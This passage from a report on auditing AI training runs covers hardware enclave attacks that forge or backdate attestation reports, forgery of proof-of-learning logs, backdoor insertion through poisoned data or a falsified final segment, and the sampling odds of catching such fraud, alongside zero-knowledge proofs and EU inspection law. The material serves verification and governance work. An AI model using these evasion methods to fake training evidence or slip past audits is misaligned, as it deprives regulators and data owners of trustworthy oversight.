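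### Leaked data and forged reports

An attack that only leaks data leaves the auditor's evidence intact, because the training program still ran as the reviewer expected and the report about it is still true. *SKYFALL* describes how a malicious host can recover parts of a protected virtual machine's state, and in one test the researchers obtained a disk-encryption key. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) concerns a weaker leak, in which a host infers sensitive data from the processor's cache behavior and timing. Intel says careful programming inside the enclave can prevent it. Leaks like these could permanently expose a hospital's scans, a developer's weights or an auditor's secret questions.

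A forged report makes the safety claim worthless. Suppose the bank in the earlier example had owned its server and extracted the signing key. It could have fine-tuned the model on a different file, then signed a report pairing the resulting model, 58c3…, with the reviewed file, b66d…. The regulator would have seen the same table, with every entry matching. The model's hash would have been genuine, since customers would be using 58c3…, but only the signature connects the model to the file, and the bank could have produced that signature itself.

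A leak can also let an attacker forge reports. TEE.fail only reads memory, but it can read the key that signs them. An auditor therefore shouldn't dismiss a flaw as a mere leak until somebody has shown that it can't expose such a key.

### Checking one machine and sending data to another

In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported a weakness in connections to enclaves. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's certificate shows whose server is at the other end. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that some attested connections send attestation evidence instead of such a certificate. The client then learns what software the server runs, but not whose server it is.

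In a diversion attack, an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world can redirect a connection to that machine, according to IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026). A hospital might release its decryption key to a compromised server in somebody's garage, believing it to be a training enclave at a well-known cloud company.

In a relay attack, the client checks a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data for a malicious one. Researchers led by Sardar tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. SC Media lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp among the affected products. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the finding but argues that the flaw lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection, not in confidential computing as a whole. Anjuna sells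 a product that it says already avoids the flaw, but its narrower reading seems right. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, also expects that checking the evidence after the encrypted connection is set up, rather than during set-up, would prevent relays.

The flaw most endangers people who send secrets to an enclave, such as data owners and auditors with private test questions. It doesn't by itself falsify a training report, because an auditor can check the report's signature no matter which connection delivered it.

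### Why training reports age badly

A regulator may rely on a training report for as long as people use the model, and a hardware flaw found at any point in that time casts doubt on the original run, whereas a customer who sends a prompt to an enclave mostly needs the hardware to be sound that day. Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, describe another software attack that can forge AMD's attestation data. They confirmed it on a chip launched in 2022 and told AMD in September 2025. If the chip had the flaw from the start, anyone who knew about it could have forged reports for nearly three years before they reported it.

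Six attacks published between October 2025 and November 2026 broke the integrity of AMD's enclaves through software: Fabricked, BadFuse, Staleus, Mior, *RMPocalypse* (2025) and *StackWarp*. More are likely, and anyone who approves a model today because of an SEV-SNP report should expect another before the model is retired.

Fewer software attacks have been published against Intel's TDX, which PAL\*M and several of the audit systems use, perhaps partly because it is hard to study. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde considered examining Intel's chips for the weakness behind Fabricked, but gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. Still, Intel (2026) released firmware in August to patch high-severity flaws in its TDX module.

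An attacker can also use a stolen key to backdate an attestation report. Suppose a developer trains a model on an ordinary server in 2026 and extracts a signing key in 2028. The developer could then sign a report of an attested run in 2026, using the auditor's original challenge if there was one. A transparency log would expose this, because a genuine 2026 report should have an entry from that year. The log wouldn't help if the developer already had the key in 2026. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod points out that a thief could extract a key months or years before a processor is installed, for example from one that is later sold second-hand.

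### What patches and revocation can repair

Once AMD has fixed a flaw such as Fabricked, a verifier can require the new firmware, since each report includes the firmware version. This protects later runs but doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw in an earlier one. Fixes also take time to reach server makers. AMD's fix for Mior is dated August 12, but the company planned to give them the update in December.

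To stop people from lying about the version, AMD derives a different signing key for each one. Shen and Qin explain the scheme, which in simplified form starts from a secret root value *s*₂₅₅ in the chip and hashes it repeatedly:

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ).

Firmware version 10 receives *s*₁₀ and derives its key from it. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so a thief who gets *s*₁₀ from old firmware can't calculate *s*₁₁, and a verifier who insists on version 11 is safe.

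BadFuse extracts the root value, which yields the key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet. Insisting on an update therefore doesn't help. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because BadFuse depends on an earlier attack that exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That reply isn't reassuring, because separate keys were meant to keep flaws in old firmware from endangering reports from new firmware. A cautious auditor could refuse Milan chips altogether.

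AMD designed the chain to let newer firmware calculate the older values, so someone who steals this year's value could sign reports that appear to come from last year's firmware.

Revocation puts a chip or key on a list that verifiers refuse to accept. It works only if somebody knows that a key has been stolen, and Chuang and colleagues took theirs from a machine that verifiers still accepted. Sakurai notes that a chip maker may also take time to act on a warning. Revoking a key discredits the genuine reports it signed along with the forged ones, unless a log shows that a report existed before the theft. Revoking one chip also leaves others open to the same attack, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors.

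### Keeping the machine out of the developer's hands

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer look after the hardware. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a neutral third party with no incentive to forge reports for the developer or steal its secrets. It suggests cloud companies, whose buildings are closely guarded and often at undisclosed locations. But a cloud company isn't neutral when it audits its own model, as in Google's pilot on its own cloud. A developer with its own data centre would have to move the run elsewhere or let an outsider control access to the servers, and it might well resist.

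The auditor then needs evidence that the run took place on those servers. Every recent processor has a unique identifier, and in Sakurai's system an organization signs a list of the identifiers of the processors it manages. The verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation report is on the list. A key stolen from another machine won't pass, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to one chip. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. Rezabek and colleagues use a separate security chip, the TPM, to tie a virtual machine to a cloud company's hardware, which takes up to about half a second. Neither delay matters for a training run that lasts days.

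Intel has a similar scheme, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. The endorsement is a signed statement of who owns a machine. It lasts five years by default and has no built-in way to revoke it, so it could still name the old owner after a sale. AMD issues special signing keys to cloud companies for the same purpose, but Shen and Qin note that the chip's own key protects the delivery of these signing keys, so BadFuse would presumably defeat them too.

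All these schemes identify who is responsible for a machine, but the auditor still has to decide whether to trust that party. A developer that owns its servers could truthfully sign an endorsement saying so, which would give the auditor no more reason to trust the developer.

Tamper-evident seals could help where the developer keeps the hardware. Discovering tampering afterwards is often enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a report is genuine, but not for a data owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, as Sakurai describes it, keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations. Its methods include visits by members and radio tags that show tampering, and new entries need a majority vote. The seals must be attached before anyone could have extracted a key. Otherwise, the installer must first reset the chip's keys, which Intel's SGX supports.

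Inspecting seals is harder on a large cluster. A run on 10,000 GPUs uses 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each. If the developer opened one of them, an inspector who checked a random tenth would have a 10% chance of inspecting it. Requiring a report from every listed chip would make it harder to forge the whole run, but one compromised server might still be enough to add poisoned updates to the training.

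### Better memory encryption and a second vendor

New chips could remove the weakness that TEE.fail and DDRop exploit. They would vary the encryption with each write to memory and keep enough information to recognize old data, a property called freshness. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied its encryption this way, but Intel dropped the feature on servers when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues say that combining varied encryption with that much memory still needs research. In the meantime, software can add random values to sensitive data, though Intel warns that this takes extra storage. Freshness also wouldn't fix flaws in a chip's start-up procedure, such as the one behind Mior.

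An auditor could also ask the developer to run the same job on two vendors' hardware, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and accept the result only if both reports contain the same hashes. Suppose the developer has a 5% chance of being able to forge a report on each system, and the two chances are independent. The chance that it can forge both is then 0.25%. But a leak from either system would expose the data. If each system independently has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 9.75%. Repeating the job therefore makes sense when the auditor is mainly worried about a false claim, but much less sense when the data must stay private, as hospital records must.

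The chances probably aren't independent, though. TEE.fail and DDRop affected both vendors, and an owner who can open one server can open the other. Placing the two machines with different neutral hosts would help, but both would probably still contain NVIDIA GPUs, so a flaw in the GPUs could undermine both reports.

The two runs would also have to produce exactly the same weights, and small rounding differences can prevent that. Using the same GPU model and software in both runs, and changing only the processor, should make a match more likely. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for training. The bank could afford to repeat its four-hour fine-tuning job, but a developer that had spent a billion dollars on a run would be more likely to agree to repeat only a few randomly chosen stretches.

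## Checking a training run without relying on an enclave

An auditor who doubts a chip maker's signature can check the training computation instead. If the developer keeps a log of the run, the auditor can repeat parts of it on other machines and see whether the results agree. The developer can also supply a mathematical proof of each training step, which anyone can check without trusting the machine that produced it. Rerunning usually requires showing the auditor the data and weights. A proof keeps them hidden, but producing one for a large language model takes about a thousand times as long as the training it covers.

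### Rerunning parts of a run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, were the first to set out such a scheme formally. They wanted to help developers prove that they had trained a disputed model, and to help companies check work they had sent to strangers' computers. The developer saves a checkpoint every *m* steps, along with a record of which examples went into each step, signatures of the data and the training settings. A verifier loads the checkpoint W_t, repeats the next *m* steps, and accepts the segment if

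d(W′_(t+m), W_(t+m)) < δ.

Here W′ is the verifier's result, W is the checkpoint in the log, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is a tolerance for small numerical differences. To save work, the verifier can repeat only the largest updates in each pass through the data, assuming that a forged log would contain big jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model.

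Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported forging logs with much less computation. They altered training examples until these appeared to produce made-up checkpoints. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, couldn't get one version of this attack to work, and found that a verifier could stop another by saving checkpoints more often. But their own attacks needed less computation and worked under many settings. Some exploited the tolerance δ, and others exploited the verifier's practice of checking the largest updates. For example, a forger could include a few honest but unusually large updates, which the verifier would check instead of the forged ones. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training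 works. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed forgery-resistant proof-of-learning as an open problem.

These attacks mostly concern a thief who wants to forge a training log for a stolen model with little computation. A developer under audit did train the model but wants to hide what it was trained on, and can use much more computation for a forgery. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this harder problem. The developer gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier promises to keep them secret.

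The crudest forgery would be to declare the finished model as the starting point. To prevent this, the developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a seed,

*s* = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ *r*),

where H is a hash function, the d's are the training records, ∘ joins strings, and *r* is a random number that the developer picks. Changing one bit of one record changes the seed and so the whole order, which makes it very hard to fit a different dataset to an existing run. As with the shuffling seeds discussed earlier, an auditor would do better to supply *r*.

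Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to spot invented checkpoints. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. For a record d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where loss is a score for how badly the model predicts. In a run of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, M was highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model had trained on the record, and then faded. Logs glued together from two runs didn't show this pattern, and neither did checkpoints made by blending two others. Testing 1% of the data was enough, and the new tests added about 1.3% to the computing that training had used.

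Only rerunning a segment can reveal data the developer left out of the log, because the verifier can't run the memorization test on records it doesn't have. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added GitHub data amounting to 5% of one segment. The weights moved further than usual, and rerunning the segment gave a clearly different result. But the researchers concede that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, and so can't detect an inserted backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to insert a backdoor. If each had 1,000 tokens, they would make up about 0.05% of a segment in this run, a hundredth of the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested.

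### The odds of catching a false segment

Suppose a developer falsified a fraction *f* of the segments, and the verifier reruns *k* of them at random. If a rerun always exposes a false segment, the sampling formula used earlier for poisoned records gives the approximate chance of catching at least one:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

The table assumes a log with 10,000 segments of equal length and a verifier who never draws the same one twice.

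| Falsified segments | Chance of a catch with 300 reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost certain | about 30 |
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Rerunning 300 segments repeats 3% of the training and would cost about $30 million for a billion-dollar run. That is a reasonable price for catching a developer that invented much of its log, but if only one segment is false, the verifier would have to repeat nearly the whole run to be confident of finding it.

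A developer may need only one segment to plant a backdoor. It would probably choose the last one, since later training might weaken the backdoor. A verifier can therefore always rerun the final segments, plus any in which the weights moved unusually far. It should still rerun randomly chosen segments as well, because a developer can prepare for a check it can predict.

The developer must also commit to the log before the verifier draws any segments. In a system from November 2026, the developer publishes one hash covering the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data). Random numbers generated after that decide which segments the verifier will rerun. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the catch rate for fabricated segments roughly matched the formula. After each draw, the developer can delete the checkpoints not needed for the reruns, which cut storage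 by a factor of 5 to 17. But because the draws happen during training, a developer that knows there will be only 300 can safely falsify the rest of the run once it has seen them all.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating from statistics about each training step, without rerunning anything. This caught some kinds of tampering, but a fabricated run that copied genuine statistics looked as normal as an honest one. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters. Checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trained a reference copy. The reruns took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. For a large model, a verifier would have to work without the reference copy.

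### Why an honest rerun doesn't match exactly

The formula assumes that a verifier can tell a false segment from an honest one, but honest reruns also produce slightly different results. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the specialized units in GPUs are a major source of such differences. Results can vary between GPU models, and even on the same GPU if it schedules the work differently.

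These differences build up over thousands of training steps, so the verifier must tolerate some mismatch in the final weights, and a developer can hide a small change within that tolerance. If two machines could produce exactly the same weights, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero, and a rerun would expose even one extra training document.

One remedy is to turn off the hardware features that make results vary. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) instead rounds intermediate results so that small errors disappear before they build up. Rounding needs care, because 2.499 and 2.501 are almost equal but round to different whole numbers. *Hawkeye* aims to reproduce the GPU's behavior instead of suppressing it.

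Exact results would also allow another kind of check, in which two companies run the same training and a referee steps in if their results differ. The referee compares their checkpoints halfway through, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 10,000 checkpoints, about 14 comparisons would locate the segment where the runs first differ, and the referee would need to rerun only that segment. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that only one of the companies has to be honest. But someone has to pay for two full training runs.

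The largest models in these rerun experiments are in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which tested language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, some trained across several machines. The system takes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step and replays random steps. The fingerprint after each step must match the one before the next step, so the developer can't easily swap in other weights between steps. A false step can still go undetected if it isn't replayed. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times as much memory.

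To reach that speed, Liu and Sharma rely on a program that signs the record on the developer's own computer. They deliberately made its code hard to read, and they assume the developer can't copy or alter it. That seems a weaker basis for trust than an enclave. Their formal design can use a cryptographic proof instead, but such proofs are much slower.

### Proving a sum without showing the numbers

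A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement might be that a particular procedure produced these weights from this dataset. The developer publishes a commitment to the data and weights, a short fingerprint that hides them but stops the developer from changing them later. The developer then writes the training procedure as a long list of equations and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy all of them.

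Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck proves such sums. Suppose a developer claims that four numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, add up to 17. The two sides treat them as values of a function at the corners of a square, so that f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 5, f(1,0) = 2 and f(1,1) = 7. The simplest formula that fits is

f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy.

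The developer commits to f, and the check goes as follows:

1. The developer sends the line 8 + x, which should equal f(x,0) + f(x,1). The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 9, add up to 17. It then picks a random x, say 10, where the line gives 18.
2. The developer sends the line −7 + 32y, which should equal f(10, y). The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, −7 and 25, add up to 18. It then picks a random y, say 4, where the line gives 121.
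3. The developer uses the commitment to prove that f(10, 4) really is 121.

If the developer had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly differ from the true one at the verifier's random x, and the developer would have to send another false line to hide the difference. Eventually its claims would contradict the commitment. A sum of a billion numbers takes only about 30 rounds. Real systems calculate modulo a huge prime, which makes a false claim extremely unlikely to pass, and they also hide the lines.

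Some operations in a language model, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as sums. For these, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct answers.

The verifier can check the proof quickly, but the developer takes a long time to produce it because it covers every intermediate value. Ordinary training uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

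### The largest models proved so far

Early systems proved the training of small networks. *zkDL* (2023) handled networks with about 10 million parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which updates its proof after each training step, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train.

Proving the training of language models became feasible when researchers turned from training all the weights to LoRA. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved LoRA steps for six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster steps, though Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported. The paper's method also ties each proof to a committed dataset and a policy for using that dataset.

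*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the newest system, proves how a finished model scores on a test. It doesn't prove that any training took place, despite having "proof of training" in its title. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score. This does a similar job to the attested audits described earlier, without relying on a chip maker. Unlike those audits, it shows the developer the questions, so the auditor can't safely reuse them.

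| System | What the developer proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training step | About 10 million parameters | Under a second |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes |
| zkLoRA | One LoRA step on one example | 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
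| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's test result | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

Verifying a zkLoRA step took less than four seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines the proofs of all its steps into a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in a fifth of a second.

The bank in the earlier example fine-tuned its model on 50,000 conversations in about four hours. At one conversation per step, zkLoRA would need between 71 and 144 days on one GPU to prove the run, not counting the commitments. After training, the bank could prove many steps in parallel, so with 100 GPUs the proof might take only a day or two. That is expensive for a four-hour job but may be feasible.

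Proving a frontier model's whole training run would be prohibitively expensive. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a LoRA step costs about a thousand times as much as running it. At that rate, proving a billion-dollar run would cost a trillion dollars, and training all the weights is harder to prove than LoRA. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the work required for the usual proofs grows in proportion to the number of training steps, and they look for a method that avoids proving each one.

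Proofs for finished models have improved quickly. A 2024 system needed about 0.39 seconds per token to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a prompt correctly. Xia and colleagues list a newer commercial prover that takes about 0.019 seconds per token for a 31-billion-parameter model. That is about 20 times faster, though the tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. With a similar gain for training, proving a run would still take about 50 times the computing resources of the run itself.

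### What each method shows

The table compares an attested run in an enclave with the two alternatives.

| | Attested run | Rerunning segments | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 1.4% for fine-tuning with PAL\*M, plus the enclave's own slowdown | The share of the run that the verifier repeats, plus storage for checkpoints | About 1,000 times the cost of a LoRA step |
| Largest test | LoRA on 8 billion parameters; 124 million from scratch | 2 billion parameters | Single LoRA steps on 13 billion parameters |
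| Who sees the secrets | Neither the host nor the auditor | The verifier | Only the developer |
| Whom the auditor must trust | The chip makers and whoever has the machine | Its own computers, or a verifier it chooses | The mathematics, and whoever reviewed the equations and the proof software |
| What it shows | A known program trained on data with a given hash | The segments checked agree with the log, within a tolerance | Every step proved satisfies the stated equations |

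An enclave is by far the cheapest way to cover every step while keeping the data secret, as long as the hardware is sound. Rerunning makes sense when the auditor distrusts the hardware but the developer will share its data. Cryptographic proofs suit small jobs where the auditor distrusts the hardware and the developer won't share its data. They would also suit a treaty between rival states, since one might refuse to trust the other's chip makers. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it examines, and among those that treaty verification needs most.

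All three methods show that the developer followed a stated procedure, but not that the procedure or its data were safe, so someone still has to examine the data. If the bank's file contained the 200 planted conversations, every rerun would match the log and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid, just as the attestation was.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes *ZkAudit*, a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request a calculation on the hidden data and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. For example, an auditor could count the conversations that mention insurance, even if nobody had thought of that question before the run.

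### Combining the methods

Rerunning exposes the data to the verifier, but the verifier could rerun the training inside a second enclave that a neutral party looks after. The developer would train in its own enclave and publish hashes of the checkpoints and data. The neutral party would then pick random segments, and the developer would send the encrypted checkpoints and records for them. The second enclave would check these against the published hashes, repeat the training steps, and report only whether the results agreed. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar, a cluster without outside connections that both sides trust. If the cluster used the same model of GPU as the original run, the check could also use a smaller tolerance for differences between the results.

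Rerunning randomly chosen segments would help if the developer had broken into its own enclave and forged the report. Suppose the developer has a 5% chance of being able to do this, and that it falsified 100 of 10,000 segments. With 300 reruns, the chance that the fraud goes undetected falls from 5% to about 0.25%. If the developer falsified only one segment, the chance falls only to 4.85%, so protection against small frauds still depends almost entirely on the first enclave.

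Some developers use chips that no outsider can buy, so a neutral party couldn't rerun even one segment. For this case, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer rerun the segment and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments and ask the developer to do the same with it, until a segment was short enough for the verifier to check on its own hardware.

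Random checks can also reduce the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier system, VeriML, in which the developer commits to its intermediate results and then proves only randomly chosen steps. VeriML worked only for simple models, but the same idea might work with zkLoRA. Proving 300 of the bank's 50,000 steps would take 10 to 21 hours on one GPU, plus the time for commitments. The regulator would have a 95% chance of catching the bank if it had falsified 1% of the steps, without seeing any conversations or trusting any chip maker. If the bank had falsified only one step, the regulator would miss it more than 99% of the time.

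## Legal powers and agreements for looking inside

The checks described so far mostly depend on the developer agreeing to them, but some developers in the European Union no longer have that choice. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand access to a model's weights and code, and a developer can't refuse because it used an enclave. A demand for training data can still fail if nobody kept the data or the keys to it.

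### What European authorities can demand

In the European Commission's current text of the AI Act, *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documents that the Act already requires from the developer of a general-purpose model, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself. The AI Office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

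Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, the Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access. The developer must also ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. If it keeps the weights in an enclave, it has to give the Commission a key or build another means of access.

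The same regulation lets the Commission tell a developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. If the logging code is part of an enclave's measured software, removing it changes the measurement, and the system that holds the keys may not release them to the new version. A developer would be wise to prepare and approve a version without the logging in advance.

Training data isn't on the regulation's list. The Commission could request it under Article 91 as additional information, or argue that evaluators need whatever employees can see. A developer could reply that Article 92 covers access to a model and that a dataset isn't part of one. Nobody seems to have tested the question yet. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The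 office will have to choose its cases carefully, because its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or migration control, *Article 74* of the EU AI Act gives national authorities "full access" to the training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system conforms to the Act, and only after checks based on the data and documents have failed to settle the question.

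These rights will matter little for now, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

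When these powers do apply, an enclave could obstruct them. The tumor detector that the three hospitals trained with a startup would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device. Article 74 obliges the provider, here the startup, to give the authority access to the training data. But the startup never had the scans in readable form, and the hospitals hold the keys. Unless its contract obliges the hospitals to open the scans to the authority, the startup could be in breach of a duty it has no way to fulfill.

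The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over certain finished AI systems, including those in very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include systems used in law enforcement and by financial institutions. Under *Article 75a*, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data and question its staff. They can also order it to retain all the data and documents they consider necessary for checking compliance. That order would be the most useful power against an enclave that keeps no records after a run, but only if officials issue it before the data is deleted. The right to enter premises applies only in the EU, and a training run may take place elsewhere.

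Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data. The duties for these models apply from August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that developers must list the websites that supplied the most data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A summary at that level of detail would be very unlikely to reveal 250 poisoned documents.

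### American state laws, and what an attestation would satisfy

California requires less. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Neither law gives officials a standing right to inspect training data, code or weights. An attorney general can still demand evidence when investigating or suing a developer, as with any other company.

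None of these provisions mentions attestation, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Duty | Could an enclave get in the way? | Would an attestation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer requests for information (EU, general-purpose models) | Only if the developer kept no readable records | No, but it could support the answers |
| Give access to the model (EU, general-purpose models) | Yes, but the developer must remove the obstacle | No, though the Commission could choose to run its own tests in an enclave |
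| Give full access to training data (EU, high-risk systems) | Yes, if other parties hold the keys | No, though an authority might accept a search tool inside the enclave for some questions |
| Show source code as a last resort (EU, high-risk systems) | Rarely, since the developer has its own code | No, but it could show that this code is the code that ran |
| Publish a summary of training data (EU and California) | Only if the developer can't see what it trained on | No, but it could show how a program compiled the summary |
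| Publish a safety framework and report incidents (California) | Hardly | No, but it could back a claim that a promised test took place |

An attestation might save an authority work even where it doesn't satisfy the duty. Suppose a developer hands over a dataset and says it trained the model on nothing else. The authority could compare the dataset's hash with the one in the training report in a day or so, whereas retraining the model to check the statement could cost as much as the original run.

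### What to keep, and who holds the keys

A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory with a key that exists only while the machine runs. When the machine shuts down, any data it hasn't written elsewhere is lost. Some enclaves can encrypt stored data with a key that only the same program on the same chip can derive, but the data becomes unreadable if the chip fails. An investigator can count on finding evidence later only if the program saves it outside the enclave, encrypted with a key that somebody else holds.

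The evidence should include the training data, program, configuration, logs and checkpoints, as well as the reward model if the developer used one. An investigator can check the saved copies against the hashes in the attestation report, but nobody can rebuild a dataset from its hash.

Storage is affordable. A checkpoint that allows training to resume takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Suppose the developer keeps 10,000 checkpoints, as in the earlier example of rerunning segments. At a dollar per terabyte a month, archiving them for five years would cost $8.4 million, less than 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar run. Ten trillion tokens of text take up only about 40 terabytes.

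The basic time limit for EU fines on developers of general-purpose models is also five years. Under the implementing regulation, the period starts on the day of the misconduct, or on the day it ends if it continues. A request for information or access restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, which court proceedings can extend. If a developer deletes its evidence after a year or two, the AI Office may be unable to prove misconduct even though it still has time to impose a fine.

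Someone also has to hold the keys to the encrypted data. A developer with the only keys can refuse to use them or claim to have lost them. Giving them only to the regulator means a thief or a careless official could expose everything. In key escrow, a third party keeps a key and releases it under agreed conditions. Splitting the key among several holders is safer still, because no single holder can read the data.

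Here is how a split that needs any two of three holders works, using small numbers. The enclave picks a secret key, 17, and a random number, 40. It forms the line

f(x) = 17 + 40x,

and keeps only remainders after division by 101. The developer receives f(1) = 57, the data owners receive f(2) = 97, and an escrow agent receives f(3) = 36. Any two of them can work out the line and find the key at f(0) = 17. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any value at zero. Real systems use far larger numbers.

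Who holds the shares matters more than the arithmetic. In this example, the developer and the data owners could block an investigation if both refused to take part. A regulator that distrusts the developer would want its own share, so that it and the escrow agent could recover the key together. Data owners would probably want the shares combined only inside an enclave running a program that everyone has approved. An investigator could then see nine suspicious scans without receiving the other 59,991.

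Retaining data can also conflict with promises made to the people it describes. If a patient withdraws consent, a hospital may have to delete that patient's scan, and the remaining data will then no longer match the hash of the whole dataset. A Merkle tree, the tree of hashes described earlier, would still let an auditor check the remaining scans one by one.

Some of these arrangements exist, while others are still ideas.

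| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Official order to retain data and documents | In EU law since July 2026, for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Release of a decryption key only to an attested program | In commercial use |
| Several signatures before a joint training job can run | Offered by Phala |
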